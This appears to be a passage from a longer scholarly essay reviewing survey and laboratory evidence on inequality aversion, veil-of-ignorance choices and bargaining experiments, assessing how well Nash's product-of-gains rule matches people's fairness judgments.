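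Someone who cares about both the total and the worst-off can easily choose the same plan as someone who multiplies gains. The three plans in the opening example have totals of 160, 150 and 135 and smallest gains of 10, 40 and 45. If a person scores each plan by a weighted average of its total and its smallest gain, plan B comes first whenever the smallest gain has between a quarter and three quarters of the weight. Plan B also has the largest product. Unlike a multiplier, though, such a person would ignore transfers between people in the middle, as many of Amiel and Cowell's students seemed to do.

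Concern for the total seems to depend on who takes part. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, replied that Engelmann and Strobel's participants were students of economics and business, who choose the subject themselves and learn early that efficiency is desirable. They found much weaker concern for the total among non-economists, and more concern for equality among women than men. This objection casts serious doubt on any precise estimate of how much the total matters. It is a weaker defence of the idea that people dislike gaps as such, because someone can give up part of the total to help the worst-off without minding how far ahead the richest person is.

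These results seem to conflict with the Bonn questionnaire, where many students threw goods away to keep a division equal. But those students were describing a fair allocation, and nobody actually lost anything through the waste. People may consider an equal division fairer and still refuse to take money from someone to achieve it.

### Leaky buckets and differences in income

Economists who study inequality call α the Atkinson parameter, after Anthony Atkinson, and usually write it as ε. The higher it is, the more total income a person would give up for equality. If two people have $10,000 and $40,000, someone with an α of 1 would consider $20,000 each just as good, even though the $50,000 total falls by 20 per cent. Someone with an α of 2 would accept $16,000 each, a fall of 36 per cent.

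Surveys often measure α with a question based on Arthur Okun's image of a leaky bucket, which carries money from the rich to the poor and loses some on the way. In *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality* (Amiel, Creedy and Hurn, 1999), a tax takes $1,000 from one person to give to another, and part of it is lost in administration. The first person is ten times as rich as the second. Respondents say how much must reach the poorer person for the transfer to be worthwhile.

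If the transfer is small compared with what both people have, an extra dollar is worth $10^{\alpha}$ times as much to the poorer person. The smallest acceptable amount is therefore $1,000 divided by $10^{\alpha}$. With an α of 1, only $100 has to arrive. The table also shows two smaller gaps, the last of which is useful for comparing income with health:

| α | Richer person has 10 times as much | Twice as much | 74 against 62 |
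|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 562 | 841 | 957 |
| 0.5 | 316 | 707 | 915 |
| 1 | 100 | 500 | 838 |
| 2 | 10 | 250 | 702 |
| 11 | Practically nothing | 0.5 | 143 |

Amiel and colleagues surveyed students in Australia and Israel and estimated α to be well below 1, substantially lower than the values economists typically use to measure inequality or design taxes. The students would not accept a loss close to $900 out of $1,000.

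A formula based on the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, generally fitted the answers better than a constant α. In its standard form, the formula subtracts half the average gap between people from the average income, so it is related to the inequality-penalised sum. The weight on each person's income depends only on their rank. With two people, an extra dollar for the poorer one is worth three times as much as a dollar for the richer one, whether the richer person has twice as much or ten times as much. With an α of 1, it would be worth twice as much in the first case and ten times as much in the second.

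In *Measuring Inequality Attitudes by Defective Leaky Buckets*, Christian Seidl argued that the questions did not let students perceive inequality the way either formula measures it, and forced them to answer as if they liked inequality. If he is right, the estimates are low partly because of how the questionnaire was designed.

*Leaky Bucket in the Real World* (2007) surveyed a representative sample of people about the economy they actually lived in. Its estimates of how much total gain people would give up for equality depended greatly on how the questions were framed. Yet whichever question was used, people with higher estimates held different opinions from those with lower ones about the level of taxation and other parts of the welfare state. The questions seem better at identifying who cares more about equality than at measuring how much a typical person cares.

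The leak may be part of the problem, because respondents have to approve of taking money from someone and losing some of it to administration. They may object to the tax or the waste rather than to the lower total. In the token experiments, nobody had to take anything from a person who already owned it.

### Why the estimates for health are so much higher

In health surveys, people typically choose between programmes that improve health by different amounts for different groups. In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016) surveyed 244 members of the public and found a median α of 10.95. *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, a later national survey with 440 usable responses, reports a median of 9.1 (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 9.7).

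The weights behind an α of 11 are less extreme than those of the minimum rule, even though 11 sounds close to it. In both surveys, a health gain for the poorest fifth of the population counted about seven times as much as the same gain for the richest fifth. In England, an α of 11 and a weight of seven together imply that the richest fifth could expect about 19 per cent more healthy life, for example 74 years instead of 62. The α is high because a ratio of only 1.19 has to be raised to about the 11th power to reach seven. If one person had ten times the income of another, an α of only about 0.85 would give the same weight.

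So part of the difference between the estimates for income and health comes from how α is calculated. People may think that the worse-off group should count several times as much, whatever the size of the gap. Their answers would then give a low α when the gap is wide and a high α when it is narrow. The success of the Gini formula with income data fits this explanation, as do the fruit problems, where no fixed α could explain the answers.

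The value of α also depends on where zero is set. If we count only the years after 50, the two groups have 12 and 24, and a weight of seven corresponds to an α of about 2.8 instead of 11. The health surveys apply α to lifetime health, whereas the product rule applies to gains from a fallback point. Suppose two groups both expect 70 healthy years and one then gains a year. Even with an α of 11, a further gain for the other group would count only about 17 per cent more than the same gain for the first. Someone could therefore have a very high α for lifetime health and still accept a rather uneven split of a few extra months between two groups that start level.

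How a study describes the groups may also affect the answers. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, a systematic review, covers 15 studies, of which eight found aversion to inequality, two found none and five had mixed results. One study that compared socioeconomic groups estimated the aversion parameter at 28.9, while another that described the groups neutrally estimated it at 5.76 to 7.63. But of the two studies that found no aversion, one compared socioeconomic groups and the other described the groups neutrally, so the labels cannot be the whole explanation. The review lists a parameter of 1 for both of these studies, although each group's health gains get equal weight only when α is 0.

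Some respondents may reject the trade-off altogether. *How robust are value judgements of health inequality aversion* (Ali, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2017) tested the effects of framing, and the review gives its implied weights as 6.8 to infinity. An infinite weight means that no gain for the better-off group could make up for a loss to the worse-off group. It is hard to know whether people who answer this way would make the same choice in a real decision about a health budget.

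The diminishing value of money cannot explain why α is higher for health than for income. If people think an extra dollar does less for the rich and also care about equality, both should raise their α for income. Health is closer to well-being than income is, so its α should then be lower, not higher. People may see health as a need and income as something its owner has at least partly earned, which would fit the contrast between needs and tastes in the surveys on just division.

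### An α of 1 as an average of different people

The typical α values closest to 1 come from the token experiment with American adults. Converted from ρ, the median α is 0.98 for the youngest quarter of participants and 1.28 for the rest. It is 0.91 for African Americans, 1.04 for Hispanics and 1.32 for non-Hispanic whites. Fisman and colleagues also found that people with low incomes were more concerned with the total than wealthier people were, the opposite of what one would expect if they were voting for their own interests.

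These medians are close together, but individual estimates vary widely within each group. All the demographic and economic characteristics combined explain only about 4 per cent of the variation in the estimates. In the UK, Robson, Doran and colleagues (2023), in *Differing Aversion to Health Inequality*, likewise found that right-wing respondents were less averse to inequality, but that political leaning explained only about 1 per cent of the variation.

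The American data also show a modest link with politics. After adjusting for personal characteristics and state, people with an α of 1 or less were 6.8 percentage points less likely to have voted for Barack Obama in 2012. Fehr and colleagues found no relation between political attitudes and the preference for equality, but the two results may not conflict, because the American link appears only after these adjustments.

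Pooling the choices of such different people can produce a result that matches the product rule even when hardly anyone follows it. Suppose that, on the line where you can keep 50 tokens or pass on 100, three people split equally, keeping 33.3 tokens and passing on 33.3, and a fourth maximises the total by passing on everything. On average, they keep 25 tokens and pass on 50, which is what the product rule recommends. An α of 1 is therefore a reasonable summary of the middle of the American sample when people share small sums, but it describes few individuals well and is much too low for lifetime health.

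## Experiments in which people choose a rule without knowing their own place

People who divide tokens with a stranger know which share is theirs, so researchers have to estimate how selfish they are before interpreting their choices. Researchers can instead have people choose before they know which share they will get. People behind this "veil of ignorance", as Rawls called it, may still care only about their own payoff, but they can't favour their own position because they don't know which it is.

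Harsanyi and Rawls both used the veil as a thought experiment but drew different conclusions. Harsanyi gave his observer an equal chance of taking anyone's place, which led him to favor maximizing the sum. Rawls's choosers don't know the odds and are settling the terms on which they and their descendants will live, so he thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, as the minimum rule does.

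If people are equally likely to end up in any position, the inequality-aversion parameter (α) also measures their caution about risk, because economists use the same formula for choices between gambles. Someone with an α of 1 would value the three plans in the opening example as much as a guaranteed 38, 49 and 45 points, so caution alone would lead them to choose plan B.

### Groups of five and four principles

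Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report 98 sessions with groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. In most of them, the group chose a principle that would determine its members' pay. A booklet described four:

- make the lowest income as high as possible (the minimum rule);
- make the average income as high as possible (the sum rule, applied to income);
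- make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a certain floor;
- make the average as high as possible while keeping the gap between the richest and the poorest within a certain limit.

A group that wanted a floor or a limit had to name the amount. Groups could also propose principles of their own.

In the basic design, participants ranked the principles after reading a short description, took a test on them and ranked them again. Each then made four practice choices. After each choice, they drew a slip from a bag. The slip assigned them to an income class and showed what they would have earned under the other principles. They earned a dollar for every $10,000 of income. After a third ranking, the group talked for about 25 minutes on average, then voted by secret ballot.

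If the vote was unanimous, the experimenters drew an income distribution that fitted the chosen principle and gave each member a random place in it. If the group couldn't agree, the experimenters drew from all the distributions. Participants then ranked the principles a final time.

The students didn't know which distributions the experimenters would use for the group payment, but the booklet contained a sample problem. The chances of landing in each class come from Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, who repeated the study with AI agents. The averages follow from those chances:

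| Income class | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (5%) | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium high (10%) | $27,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium (50%) | $24,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium low (25%) | $13,000 | $17,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Low (10%) | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| Average | $20,750 | $19,150 | $19,850 | $18,050 |

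Distribution 1 has the highest average, and distribution 4 has the highest minimum. A floor of $14,000 leads to distribution 3, and a limit of $15,000 on the gap leads to distribution 2.

The groups chose as follows. The first column gives Deck and colleagues' count for the baseline study, and the second covers all the groups that reached a decision in any version of the experiment:

| Principle | Baseline study (34 groups) | All versions (81 groups) |
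|---|---|---|
| Highest average with a floor | 23 (68%) | 63 (78%) |
| Highest average | 1 (3%) | 10 (12%) |
| Highest average with a limit on the gap | 2 (6%) | 7 (9%) |
| Highest minimum | 1 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| No agreement | 7 (21%) | Not counted |

All seven groups that failed to agree were in Poland, where the experimenters called for a vote after five minutes and stopped at the first deadlock. Every North American group that needed a unanimous vote reached one. The floor was the most popular choice at all four universities, although Manitoba then had a socialist government and Poland had a communist one.

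Groups differed more in the size of the floor they set than in the principle they chose. The average floor was between $10,000 and $11,500 at each North American site and nearly $20,000 in Poland. Groups whose members more strongly favoured redistribution set higher floors.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer checked whether the size of the floors depended on the experiment's design. In some sessions they widened the range of payoffs, presented the payoffs as losses from a $40 credit, or removed every mention of justice. None of these changes significantly affected the floors, but the comparisons had only three to seven groups on each side, so the researchers could have missed fairly large effects.

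### What choosing a floor says about the product

The winning principle covers a range of rules, because the groups set the floor themselves, at amounts from $2,000 to $24,000. A floor of zero gives the sum rule, and the highest floor that any distribution can meet gives the minimum rule. This flexibility probably made agreement easier, since people who disagreed about how much to help the poor could still vote for the same principle.

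At all three North American sites, the median floor was below $12,000. A floor that low makes no difference in the sample problem, because nobody in distribution 1 gets less than $12,000. But other problems included lower incomes. On one slip, the lowest class received $6,000 in the distribution with the highest average, so a floor of $10,000 would have changed the outcome.

The product rule wasn't among the four principles, so the votes bear on it only indirectly. Whether a floor agrees with the product depends on the options. Here are the plans from the opening example, followed by a separate choice between two other plans:

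| Choice | Plan | Gains | Total | Product | Meets a floor of 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 90, 60, 10 | 160 | 54,000 | No |
| 1 | B | 60, 50, 40 | 150 | 120,000 | Yes |
| 1 | C | 45, 45, 45 | 135 | 91,125 | Yes |
| 2 | K | 100, 95, 40 | 235 | 380,000 | Yes |
| 2 | L | 75, 75, 70 | 220 | 393,750 | Yes |

With a floor of 30, the best plans are B in the first choice and K in the second. Plan B also has the largest product in the first choice, but in the second, K has the largest sum and L has the largest product.

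In the booklet's sample problem, distribution 1 has the highest average. It also has the largest product if the fallback is no income and each class counts in proportion to its size. A person needs an α above about 1.35 to prefer distribution 3. Someone who insisted on a floor of $14,000 was therefore asking for more equality than the product rule would give, while a floor of $10,500 would have led to the same distribution as the product rule.

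Traub, Seidl and colleagues (2003), in *Friedman, Harsanyi, Rawls, Boulding*, tested a product rule more directly. They compared people's choices among income distributions with ten standards, including a Cobb–Douglas function, which multiplies incomes after raising each to a power. The Cobb–Douglas function and leximin both fitted poorly. Expected utility fitted much better, as did a standard named after the economist Kenneth Boulding, who had argued for a floor under incomes with room to rise above it. This counts against the idea that people behind a veil choose by a product rule, although multiplying people's incomes differs from multiplying their gains from a fallback point.

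### Whether the veil produced the agreement

Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that people who choose a principle without knowing their own place have to reason impartially, so the principle they choose has a claim to be the right one. Judging by their data, many participants had already made up their minds. After reading only a short description, 57 per cent of 414 students ranked the floor principle first. The practice rounds left that share unchanged, and the group discussion raised it to 70 per cent.

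Support for the highest average rose from 20 to 26 per cent by the end of the practice rounds and fell back to 19 per cent after the discussion. Only 10 per cent ranked the minimum rule first at the start, and this fell to 4 per cent after the discussion.

In sessions where the experimenters imposed the floor principle without discussion, the rankings hardly changed. Frohlich and Oppenheimer take this as evidence that deliberating behind the veil changes people's minds. But the discussion also put pressure on people to agree, since a group that did not agree lost control over how its pay was distributed. In 74 per cent of the groups that voted unanimously, at least one member preferred a different principle.

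A later experiment, Bruner's *Decisions behind the veil* (2018), found much more support for the sum. It included fair equality of opportunity, a principle of Rawls's that previous experiments had left out. Participants widely supported both this principle and utilitarianism, but they gave utilitarianism strict priority, so opportunity mattered only when it didn't conflict with the total. Rawls put fair opportunity ahead of making the worst position as good as possible. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups seldom chose the highest average, so support for the sum may depend a good deal on the alternatives. When a floor is available, it offers a compromise to people who want a high average but worry about the poor.

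### Caution or fairness

The main objection to all these experiments is that they measure attitudes to risk. Frohlich and Oppenheimer had themselves based their prediction of a floor partly on a model by Roger Howe and John Roemer, in which moderately cautious people choose a floor and otherwise leave incomes unconstrained. The philosopher R. M. Hare had similarly argued that people insure their houses against fire but don't arrange their whole lives around the worst thing that could happen. He thought Rawls's arguments supported this kind of insurance, which a floor provides, rather than the minimum rule.

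This is less of a problem for Harsanyi, who wanted choices under risk to settle the matter. His theory predicts that people will choose the highest average utility, not the highest average income, and that may well require an income floor if money has diminishing value. So the unpopularity of the highest average income is hardly evidence against his theory.

One reply to the objection is that the stakes were too small for caution to matter much, since few people would pay a lot to insure against such small losses. On the slip with the $6,000 income, a participant in the lowest class earned 60 cents under the highest-average rule and $1.30 under the minimum rule. Even the group payment could reach only about $40.

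But participants may have imagined living on the incomes in the tables. In the discussions, they talked about hunger, education, crime and the incentive to work, as if they were designing a real society. Someone who pictures the lowest income as real poverty has a reason to be cautious, however much the experimenters pay. Participants also expressed plenty of concern for other people, so we can't tell from the discussions whether caution or concern for others mattered more.

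Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, designed an experiment to separate the desire for insurance from concern for equality itself. People chose more equal distributions behind the veil than when they knew their own position, but only a minority followed the minimum rule. Many wanted equality for both reasons. An earlier version of the paper reports that men mostly wanted insurance, while women also cared about equality itself. It also argues that someone with any degree of caution could choose the minimum rule if they cared enough about equality, contrary to the utilitarian claim that only an infinitely cautious person would.

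Seidl, Traub and Schmidt likewise found, in *An Experimental Study on Individual Choice, Social Welfare, and Social Preferences*, that people's attitudes to risk didn't adequately reflect their attitudes to inequality. So caution explains some of what people choose behind a veil, but probably not all of it. When a choice made behind a veil matches the product, we can't tell from that choice how much of an α near 1 comes from a view about fairness.

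### Outside umpires

An experimenter can remove the personal risk by asking people to choose for others. Traub and colleagues had the same participants choose both as future recipients and as umpires with no stake. When participants didn't know the odds of landing in each position, they were on average less averse to inequality as umpires than as recipients. About half became less averse, a quarter became more averse and a quarter didn't change. When they knew the odds, the pattern reversed, and about half became more averse to inequality as umpires.

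*To be or not to be involved* (Amiel, Cowell and Gaertner, 2006) used questionnaires to compare the same two perspectives and found systematic differences that held across cultures. *Whose impartiality?* (Aguiar, Becker and Miller, 2010) reports that in the version published in 2009, detached observers were more willing than people who imagined being affected to accept policies that moved income from the poor to the rich.

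Aguiar and colleagues' own experiment, with 192 people at a German university, found the opposite. Three people started with unequal amounts, and participants decided how to divide another 180 units among them. If the three had 0, 20 and 100 units, for example, giving them 100, 80 and 0 would leave each with 100. Outside observers equalised the final amounts in 68 per cent of their decisions, and people behind a veil did so in 57 per cent.

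A third set of participants also had no stake, but the experimenters gave each of them a low, medium or high starting amount like those of the recipients. They equalised in only 54 per cent of cases. When they did not, they tended to favour the recipient whose starting position matched their own, so having nothing to gain was evidently not enough to make them impartial.

More cautious people behind the veil divided the money more equally, while Aguiar and colleagues found no significant effect of caution among outside observers. The difference between the groups is less clear than this suggests, because the estimated effect for the observers was still about two thirds as large and was much less precise, coming from 42 people instead of 156. *Justice under Uncertainty* reports that even uninvolved people's allocations correlated with their own risk preferences when some of the recipients faced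 uncertainty. When nothing was uncertain, almost all of them divided the resources equally.

These comparisons make it hard to infer an onlooker's judgment from a choice behind a veil. Outsiders are sometimes more averse to inequality than people with a stake and sometimes less, so no simple correction will convert such a choice into an outsider's judgment. The people who advised the health department in Moore and colleagues' survey were outsiders who knew exactly what each group would get. The risk objection therefore applies much less to their answers, and the popularity of floors behind a veil neither confirms nor refutes their preference for the option with the largest product of gains.

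Aguiar and colleagues' outside observers were in the position closest to theirs, but those observers could choose equality without lowering the total, because the recipients shared 180 units however they were divided. The sum rule therefore rated every division equally good. The product rule's answer depends on the fallback. If it multiplies final amounts, it equalises them if the 180 units are enough, but if it multiplies gains over the starting amounts, it gives everyone 60. An experimenter could learn more by giving outsiders and people behind a veil the same problems, in which the sum, the product and a floor favour different options.

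## What people agree on when they bargain

Nash's theory is about two bargainers who know what each would gain from every possible deal, rather than outsiders or people behind a veil of ignorance. It predicts that the two will agree on the deal with the largest product of gains, which is why Moore and colleagues link a preference for that option to agreement. Since the 1970s, economists have tested this prediction by having pairs of people bargain for money, and most of the results go against it.

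### A game that separates four rules

Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, designed a game in which four rules give clearly different answers. Player I and player II each claimed some lottery tickets without seeing the other's claim. If the two claims were compatible, both players got what they had claimed. Otherwise both got nothing. The rules recommend these claims:

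| Rule | Player I | Player II | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (equal gains) | 4.1 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 16.8 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.8 | 3.4 | 10.2 | 23.1 |
| Product | 8.4 | 2.9 | 11.3 | 24.4 |
| Sum | 9.9 | 2.1 | 12.0 | 20.8 |

Each ticket added one percentage point to a player's chance of winning $10 in a draw held after every ten games, so a tenth of a ticket was worth about a penny.

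The experiment involved 21 groups of 12 students at the University of Michigan. Each student played ten practice games against computer opponents, which gradually converged on one of the four points in the table. The students then played 40 real games against other members of their group, changing partners each time and taking each role about half the time. The screen showed the other players' latest claims. In 16 of the groups, it also showed how many tickets a claim would win on average against those claims.

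After the last game, the students said what they thought would be a fair amount for each player. The table averages the groups' median claims and median answers:

| Practice led towards | Groups | First real games (I and II) | Last games (I and II) | Fair for player I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 5 | 4.8 and 3.8 | 6.7 and 3.5 | 6.2 |
| Equal gains, without the display of average winnings | 5 | 5.0 and 3.9 | 7.3 and 3.3 | 6.4 |
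| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 3 | 6.5 and 3.3 | 7.6 and 3.2 | 7.5 |
| Product | 3 | 8.0 and 3.0 | 8.3 and 3.0 | 8.1 |
| Sum | 5 | 9.0 and 2.3 | 8.5 and 2.8 | 8.3 |

Neither equal gains nor the largest sum lasted. The sum's failure is surprising because people who alternate between the roles do best in the long run by sticking to it. They would average 6 tickets a game, compared with 5.65 at the point with the largest product and 4.1 with equal gains. The largest sum was also the hardest point to get groups to start from, though Binmore and colleagues had thought it might be particularly attractive.

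The game's rules explain the drift. The computer sometimes accepted two claims that were slightly too large together, but was less likely to do so the larger they were. A player who asked for 1 per cent more therefore gained 1 per cent if the computer accepted, but ran a greater risk of getting nothing. Play is stable when neither player can do better by changing their claim. At that point, a 1 per cent increase in either claim adds the same risk, so one player can ask for 1 per cent more at no extra risk only if the other asks for 1 per cent less. The same trade-off holds where the product of the two players' gains is largest, and Nash had devised this kind of game to show how self-interested play could lead there.

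If tickets were perfectly divisible, only one point would be stable, and it would be close to the product's point. But players could change their claims only in steps of a tenth of a ticket, which left 12 stable pairs of claims, from 6.3 and 3.6 to 9.3 and 2.5. This range also includes the Kalai–Smorodinsky point. Groups ended very close to one of these pairs, and by then the median player could typically have gained only about a third of a penny per game by changing their claim. Where groups ended in the range depended on where they had started. Those that began at equal gains and had the full display finished near the Kalai–Smorodinsky point, well before reaching the product's point.

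So the results support Nash's account of strategic play better than they support the largest product as the single answer. The product was nearly the same wherever the groups ended up. Player I's median claim in the last games ranged from 6.35 to 9.3 across the groups, but the product of the two median claims stayed between about 23 and 25.

### How practice changed what people called fair

All 21 groups played for the same prizes, but the amounts they called fair for player I varied as much as their final claims did. When one group's final claim was a ticket higher than another's, the amount it called fair was also about a ticket higher on average. Final claims account for 73 per cent of the variation between groups in what they called fair.

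The ten practice games influenced where a group ended up, and its members then described something close to that outcome as fair. Students who had brought a fixed standard of fairness to the laboratory, such as equal gains, would have described the same outcome as fair whether their group had ended at 6.7 or 8.5. Binmore and colleagues conclude that norms guide behaviour, but that strategic pressures shape the norms over time, mostly without people noticing.

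Some students may have taken "fair" to mean "normal", or wanted to justify how they had just played. Nearly two thirds also said it was acceptable in such a situation to use whatever bargaining power one has, so they may not have had a strong view of what was fair. Individual answers varied much more than the group figures suggest, and a person's own last claim accounts for only 14 per cent of that variation. The five groups that were not shown average winnings moved even further from equal gains than those that were, which counts against the objection that the display encouraged people to maximise their own tickets.

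This also affects how we should interpret surveys of onlookers. People who have never played a game may still base their answers on arrangements they know from work, family or public services. Their answers would then partly reflect local practice, and could change after they had lived with a different rule for a while.

### Equal chips or equal money

The Michigan students could not talk to each other. Bargainers who can negotiate freely favour equality much more strongly, and what they equalise depends on what they know.

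If units are arbitrary, as Nash assumed, two people should divide a pile of chips the same way even after one person's chips become worth twice as much money. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe an early test by Nydegger and Owen, who had pairs of students bargain face to face. Ten pairs divided a dollar, and all split it equally. Another ten pairs divided 60 chips, each worth one cent to the first person and two cents to the second. The product rule gives each person 30 chips, worth 30 and 60 cents. All ten pairs instead agreed on 40 chips for the first person and 20 for the second, so that both earned 40 cents.

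Those students knew what the chips were worth to both of them. In an experiment published in 1979, Roth and Malouf varied this knowledge. Anonymous pairs used computers to negotiate over 100 lottery tickets, each giving its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning a prize set for that player. In one game, the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. Under the product rule, each player should get 50 tickets, because changing a player's prize only changes the unit in which that player's gain is measured. For their expected winnings to be equal, the player with the smaller prize would need 75 tickets and the other 25.

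When both players knew both prizes, the one with the smaller prize got about 35 more tickets than the other player on average. This split was closer to equal expected winnings than to equal tickets. When each player knew only their own prize, they split the tickets almost equally. The difference between the two conditions was clear, although there were only 11 pairs in the first and 8 in the second.

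The near-equal split of tickets fits Nash's product rule, but players may have chosen it because equal tickets were the only kind of equality both could see. Roth and Malouf checked this with another game, in which player 1 had to give up two chips for player 2 to gain one. Player 1 could get at most 150 chips, and player 2 at most 75. Under the product rule, player 1 would get 75 and player 2 would get 37.5. Pairs who knew only the value of their own chips mostly chose 50 each. When the chips had different values and both players knew them, the average agreement lay between equal chips and equal money.

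Roth and Murnighan (1982) point out in *The Role of Information in Bargaining* that game theorists commonly assume a game's formal structure contains everything relevant to rational play. Whether a player knew the other's prize changed the agreements, even though the structure Nash used does not include that knowledge.

The bargainers usually accepted inequality when it helped one player without hurting the other. In another game, a pair could agree on equal chances of 30 per cent of winning a larger prize, or raise one player's chance to 60 per cent without lowering the other's. The pair agreed on 60 and 30 in 17 of 19 trials.

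### Hens, eggs and the option of walking away

*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) reports a broader test with 210 volunteers in Paris and Tokyo. Pairs had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens and could send each other offers and messages. Each egg a hen laid earned its owner one cent or one yen. The 12 problems differed in how many eggs each person's hens laid, how heavily the experimenters taxed large earnings, and how many hens each person would have if they did not agree.

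About 86 per cent of the bargains ended in agreement, and nearly all the agreements used every hen. The next table shows how often the agreements matched each rule exactly and how far they were from it on average. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the rules sometimes give the same result.

| Rule | Exact matches | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal earnings | 45.5% | 20.6 |
| Equal earnings, unless someone would do better by walking away | 43.0% | 11.7 |
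| Product | 27.7% | 17.3 |
| Equal gains over the fallback | 24.4% | 15.2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 12.7% | 17.3 |

The second rule, "deal me out", splits equally unless that would leave one person with less than their fallback, in which case that person gets their fallback and the other gets the rest. On average, this rule comes closest to what people agree on. An equal split is the most common agreement, but when fallbacks are very unequal, pairs who reject it often end up far from it.

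As in the earlier experiments, the units affected what people agreed on. When everyone's hens laid the same number of eggs and the fallbacks were equal, about 90 per cent of the agreements split the hens equally. When one person's hens laid twice as many eggs, the most common agreement gave that person 50 hens and the other 100, so both earned 100. The product rule would still have given them 75 hens each. The pattern held in further sessions where the experimenters replaced the hens with tokens.

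A person's fallback affected their final share much less than the product rule predicts. Under that rule, an extra hen in the fallback should add half a hen to the final share when there is no tax. The actual increase was about a tenth of a hen in most problems, and about three tenths where an equal split would have left someone below their fallback.

In one problem, the two people would have earned 180 and 30 without a deal. Under the product rule, they would get 210 and 45. More than half of the pairs who agreed chose a deal that left one person with less than they would have earned without it. In this problem and a similar one with a tax, about 19 per cent of agreements gave both people 100. Often the person with the weaker fallback had opened by proposing equal earnings and refused to take less, and the other person gave in. When equal earnings would have cost the person with the stronger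 fallback 62 per cent of it, no pair chose them.

Nash assumed that nobody would accept less than their fallback, and later theorists mostly took this for granted. These agreements suggest that some people care enough about equality to accept less, at least when they give up only a moderate amount. They also make it harder to test whether onlookers think like negotiators by improving one group's fallback. If real negotiators respond so weakly to fallbacks, an onlooker who imagines a realistic negotiation might barely respond either. Surprisingly, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues' onlookers followed bargaining models more closely than these bargainers did, although the onlookers were judging different kinds of negotiation from the ones these bargainers took part in.

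### Equality against a larger total

Bargaining over a fixed sum, like a standard dictator game, can't show how much total gain people would give up for equality. In *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining*, Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018) gave 112 people at the University of East Anglia 22 problems in which the total varied. Pairs could chat and had two minutes to agree on one of two or three listed deals. 20 points were worth £1, and a pair that failed to agree got nothing.

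In each problem below, one deal is equal and the other gives one person more. The fifth column shows how large the inequality-aversion parameter (α) must be for the equal deal to rank higher. In the last column, pairs could also choose the mirror image of the unequal deal, which favours the other person.

| Equal deal | Unequal deal | Sum picks | Product picks | Equality wins if α is above | Chose equality from two deals | Chose equality from three deals |
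|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 80 | 40 and 120 | Either | Equal | 0 | 93% | 95% |
| 70 and 70 | 40 and 120 | Unequal | Equal | 0.9 | 91% | 83% |
| 60 and 60 | 40 and 120 | Unequal | Unequal | 2.0 | 64% | 79% |
| 50 and 50 | 40 and 70 | Unequal | Unequal | 2.5 | 61% | 71% |
| 50 and 50 | 40 and 120 | Unequal | Unequal | 3.9 | 32% | 46% |
| 50 and 50 | 40 and 240 | Unequal | Unequal | 4.1 | 30% | 36% |

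The sum and the product strictly disagree only in the second row. There, the great majority of pairs chose the deal with the largest product, but it was also the equal deal. In the next two rows, most pairs chose the equal deal even though it had neither the largest sum nor the largest product. The minimum rule would pick the equal deal in every row, but in the last two rows most pairs with two deals to choose from took the unequal one.

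When people bargain over two deals, support for the equal deal falls steadily as the inequality aversion (α) needed to prefer it rises, and drops below half somewhere between an α of 2.5 and 3.9. That is much more aversion to inequality than the product rule implies. But this support may not reflect a view about fairness, because the person who would get only 40 from the unequal deal has a selfish reason to hold out for the equal one.

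Hardly anyone chose equality when it made both people worse off, unlike the Bonn students who opted on paper to throw goods away. None of the 56 pairs whose only options were 50 each or 60 and 240 settled on 50 each.

### When an extra option changes the answer

Under Nash's disputed condition about bargains dropping out, a pair that would choose the equal deal from three options should still choose it when one of the other two is removed. But in five of the six rows above, bargainers chose the equal deal more often with the third option than without it. Across all 11 pairs of matching problems, they chose it 39.6 per cent of the time with three deals and 35.0 per cent with two. The difference is small and only just statistically significant.

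Galeotti and colleagues think the mirror-image deal makes the equal one look like a compromise between two extremes. It also means each person favours a different deal, so equality may be an easy way to end the dispute. Many pairs instead played rock-paper-scissors over the chat to decide who would get the larger amount. If the amounts are 40 and 120, each person gets 80 on average, so they can have equal chances without giving up the larger total.

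Navarro and Veszteg found no violation of the same condition. They used taxes to reduce the value of some divisions but not the one the product rule recommends, and the agreements hardly changed. The two results may be compatible, because the tax affected divisions that few pairs would have chosen anyway, whereas the mirror-image deal was one person's favourite.

A stronger test comes from the University of York. Bone, Hey and Suckling (2006), in *What Price Compromise?*, had pairs choose a bag from which to draw a ball. A yellow ball won a prize for one player and a blue ball won one for the other, while a red ball meant that neither won. Bag C came in two versions, and each pair saw only one of them:

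| Bag | Yellow, blue and red balls | Chances of winning | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 2, 0 | 75% and 25% | 100 | 1,875 |
| B | 2, 6, 0 | 25% and 75% | 100 | 1,875 |
| C, one red ball | 4, 4, 1 | 44% and 44% | 89 | 1,975 |
| C, two red balls | 4, 4, 2 | 40% and 40% | 80 | 1,600 |

With two red balls, bag C has neither the highest sum nor the highest product of the players' gains. Giving one player's gain more weight in the product doesn't put C first, because that player's favourite bag then scores higher. Concern for the other player makes C even less attractive, since nobody wins if a red ball is drawn. But anyone with an α above about 1.5 would prefer C.

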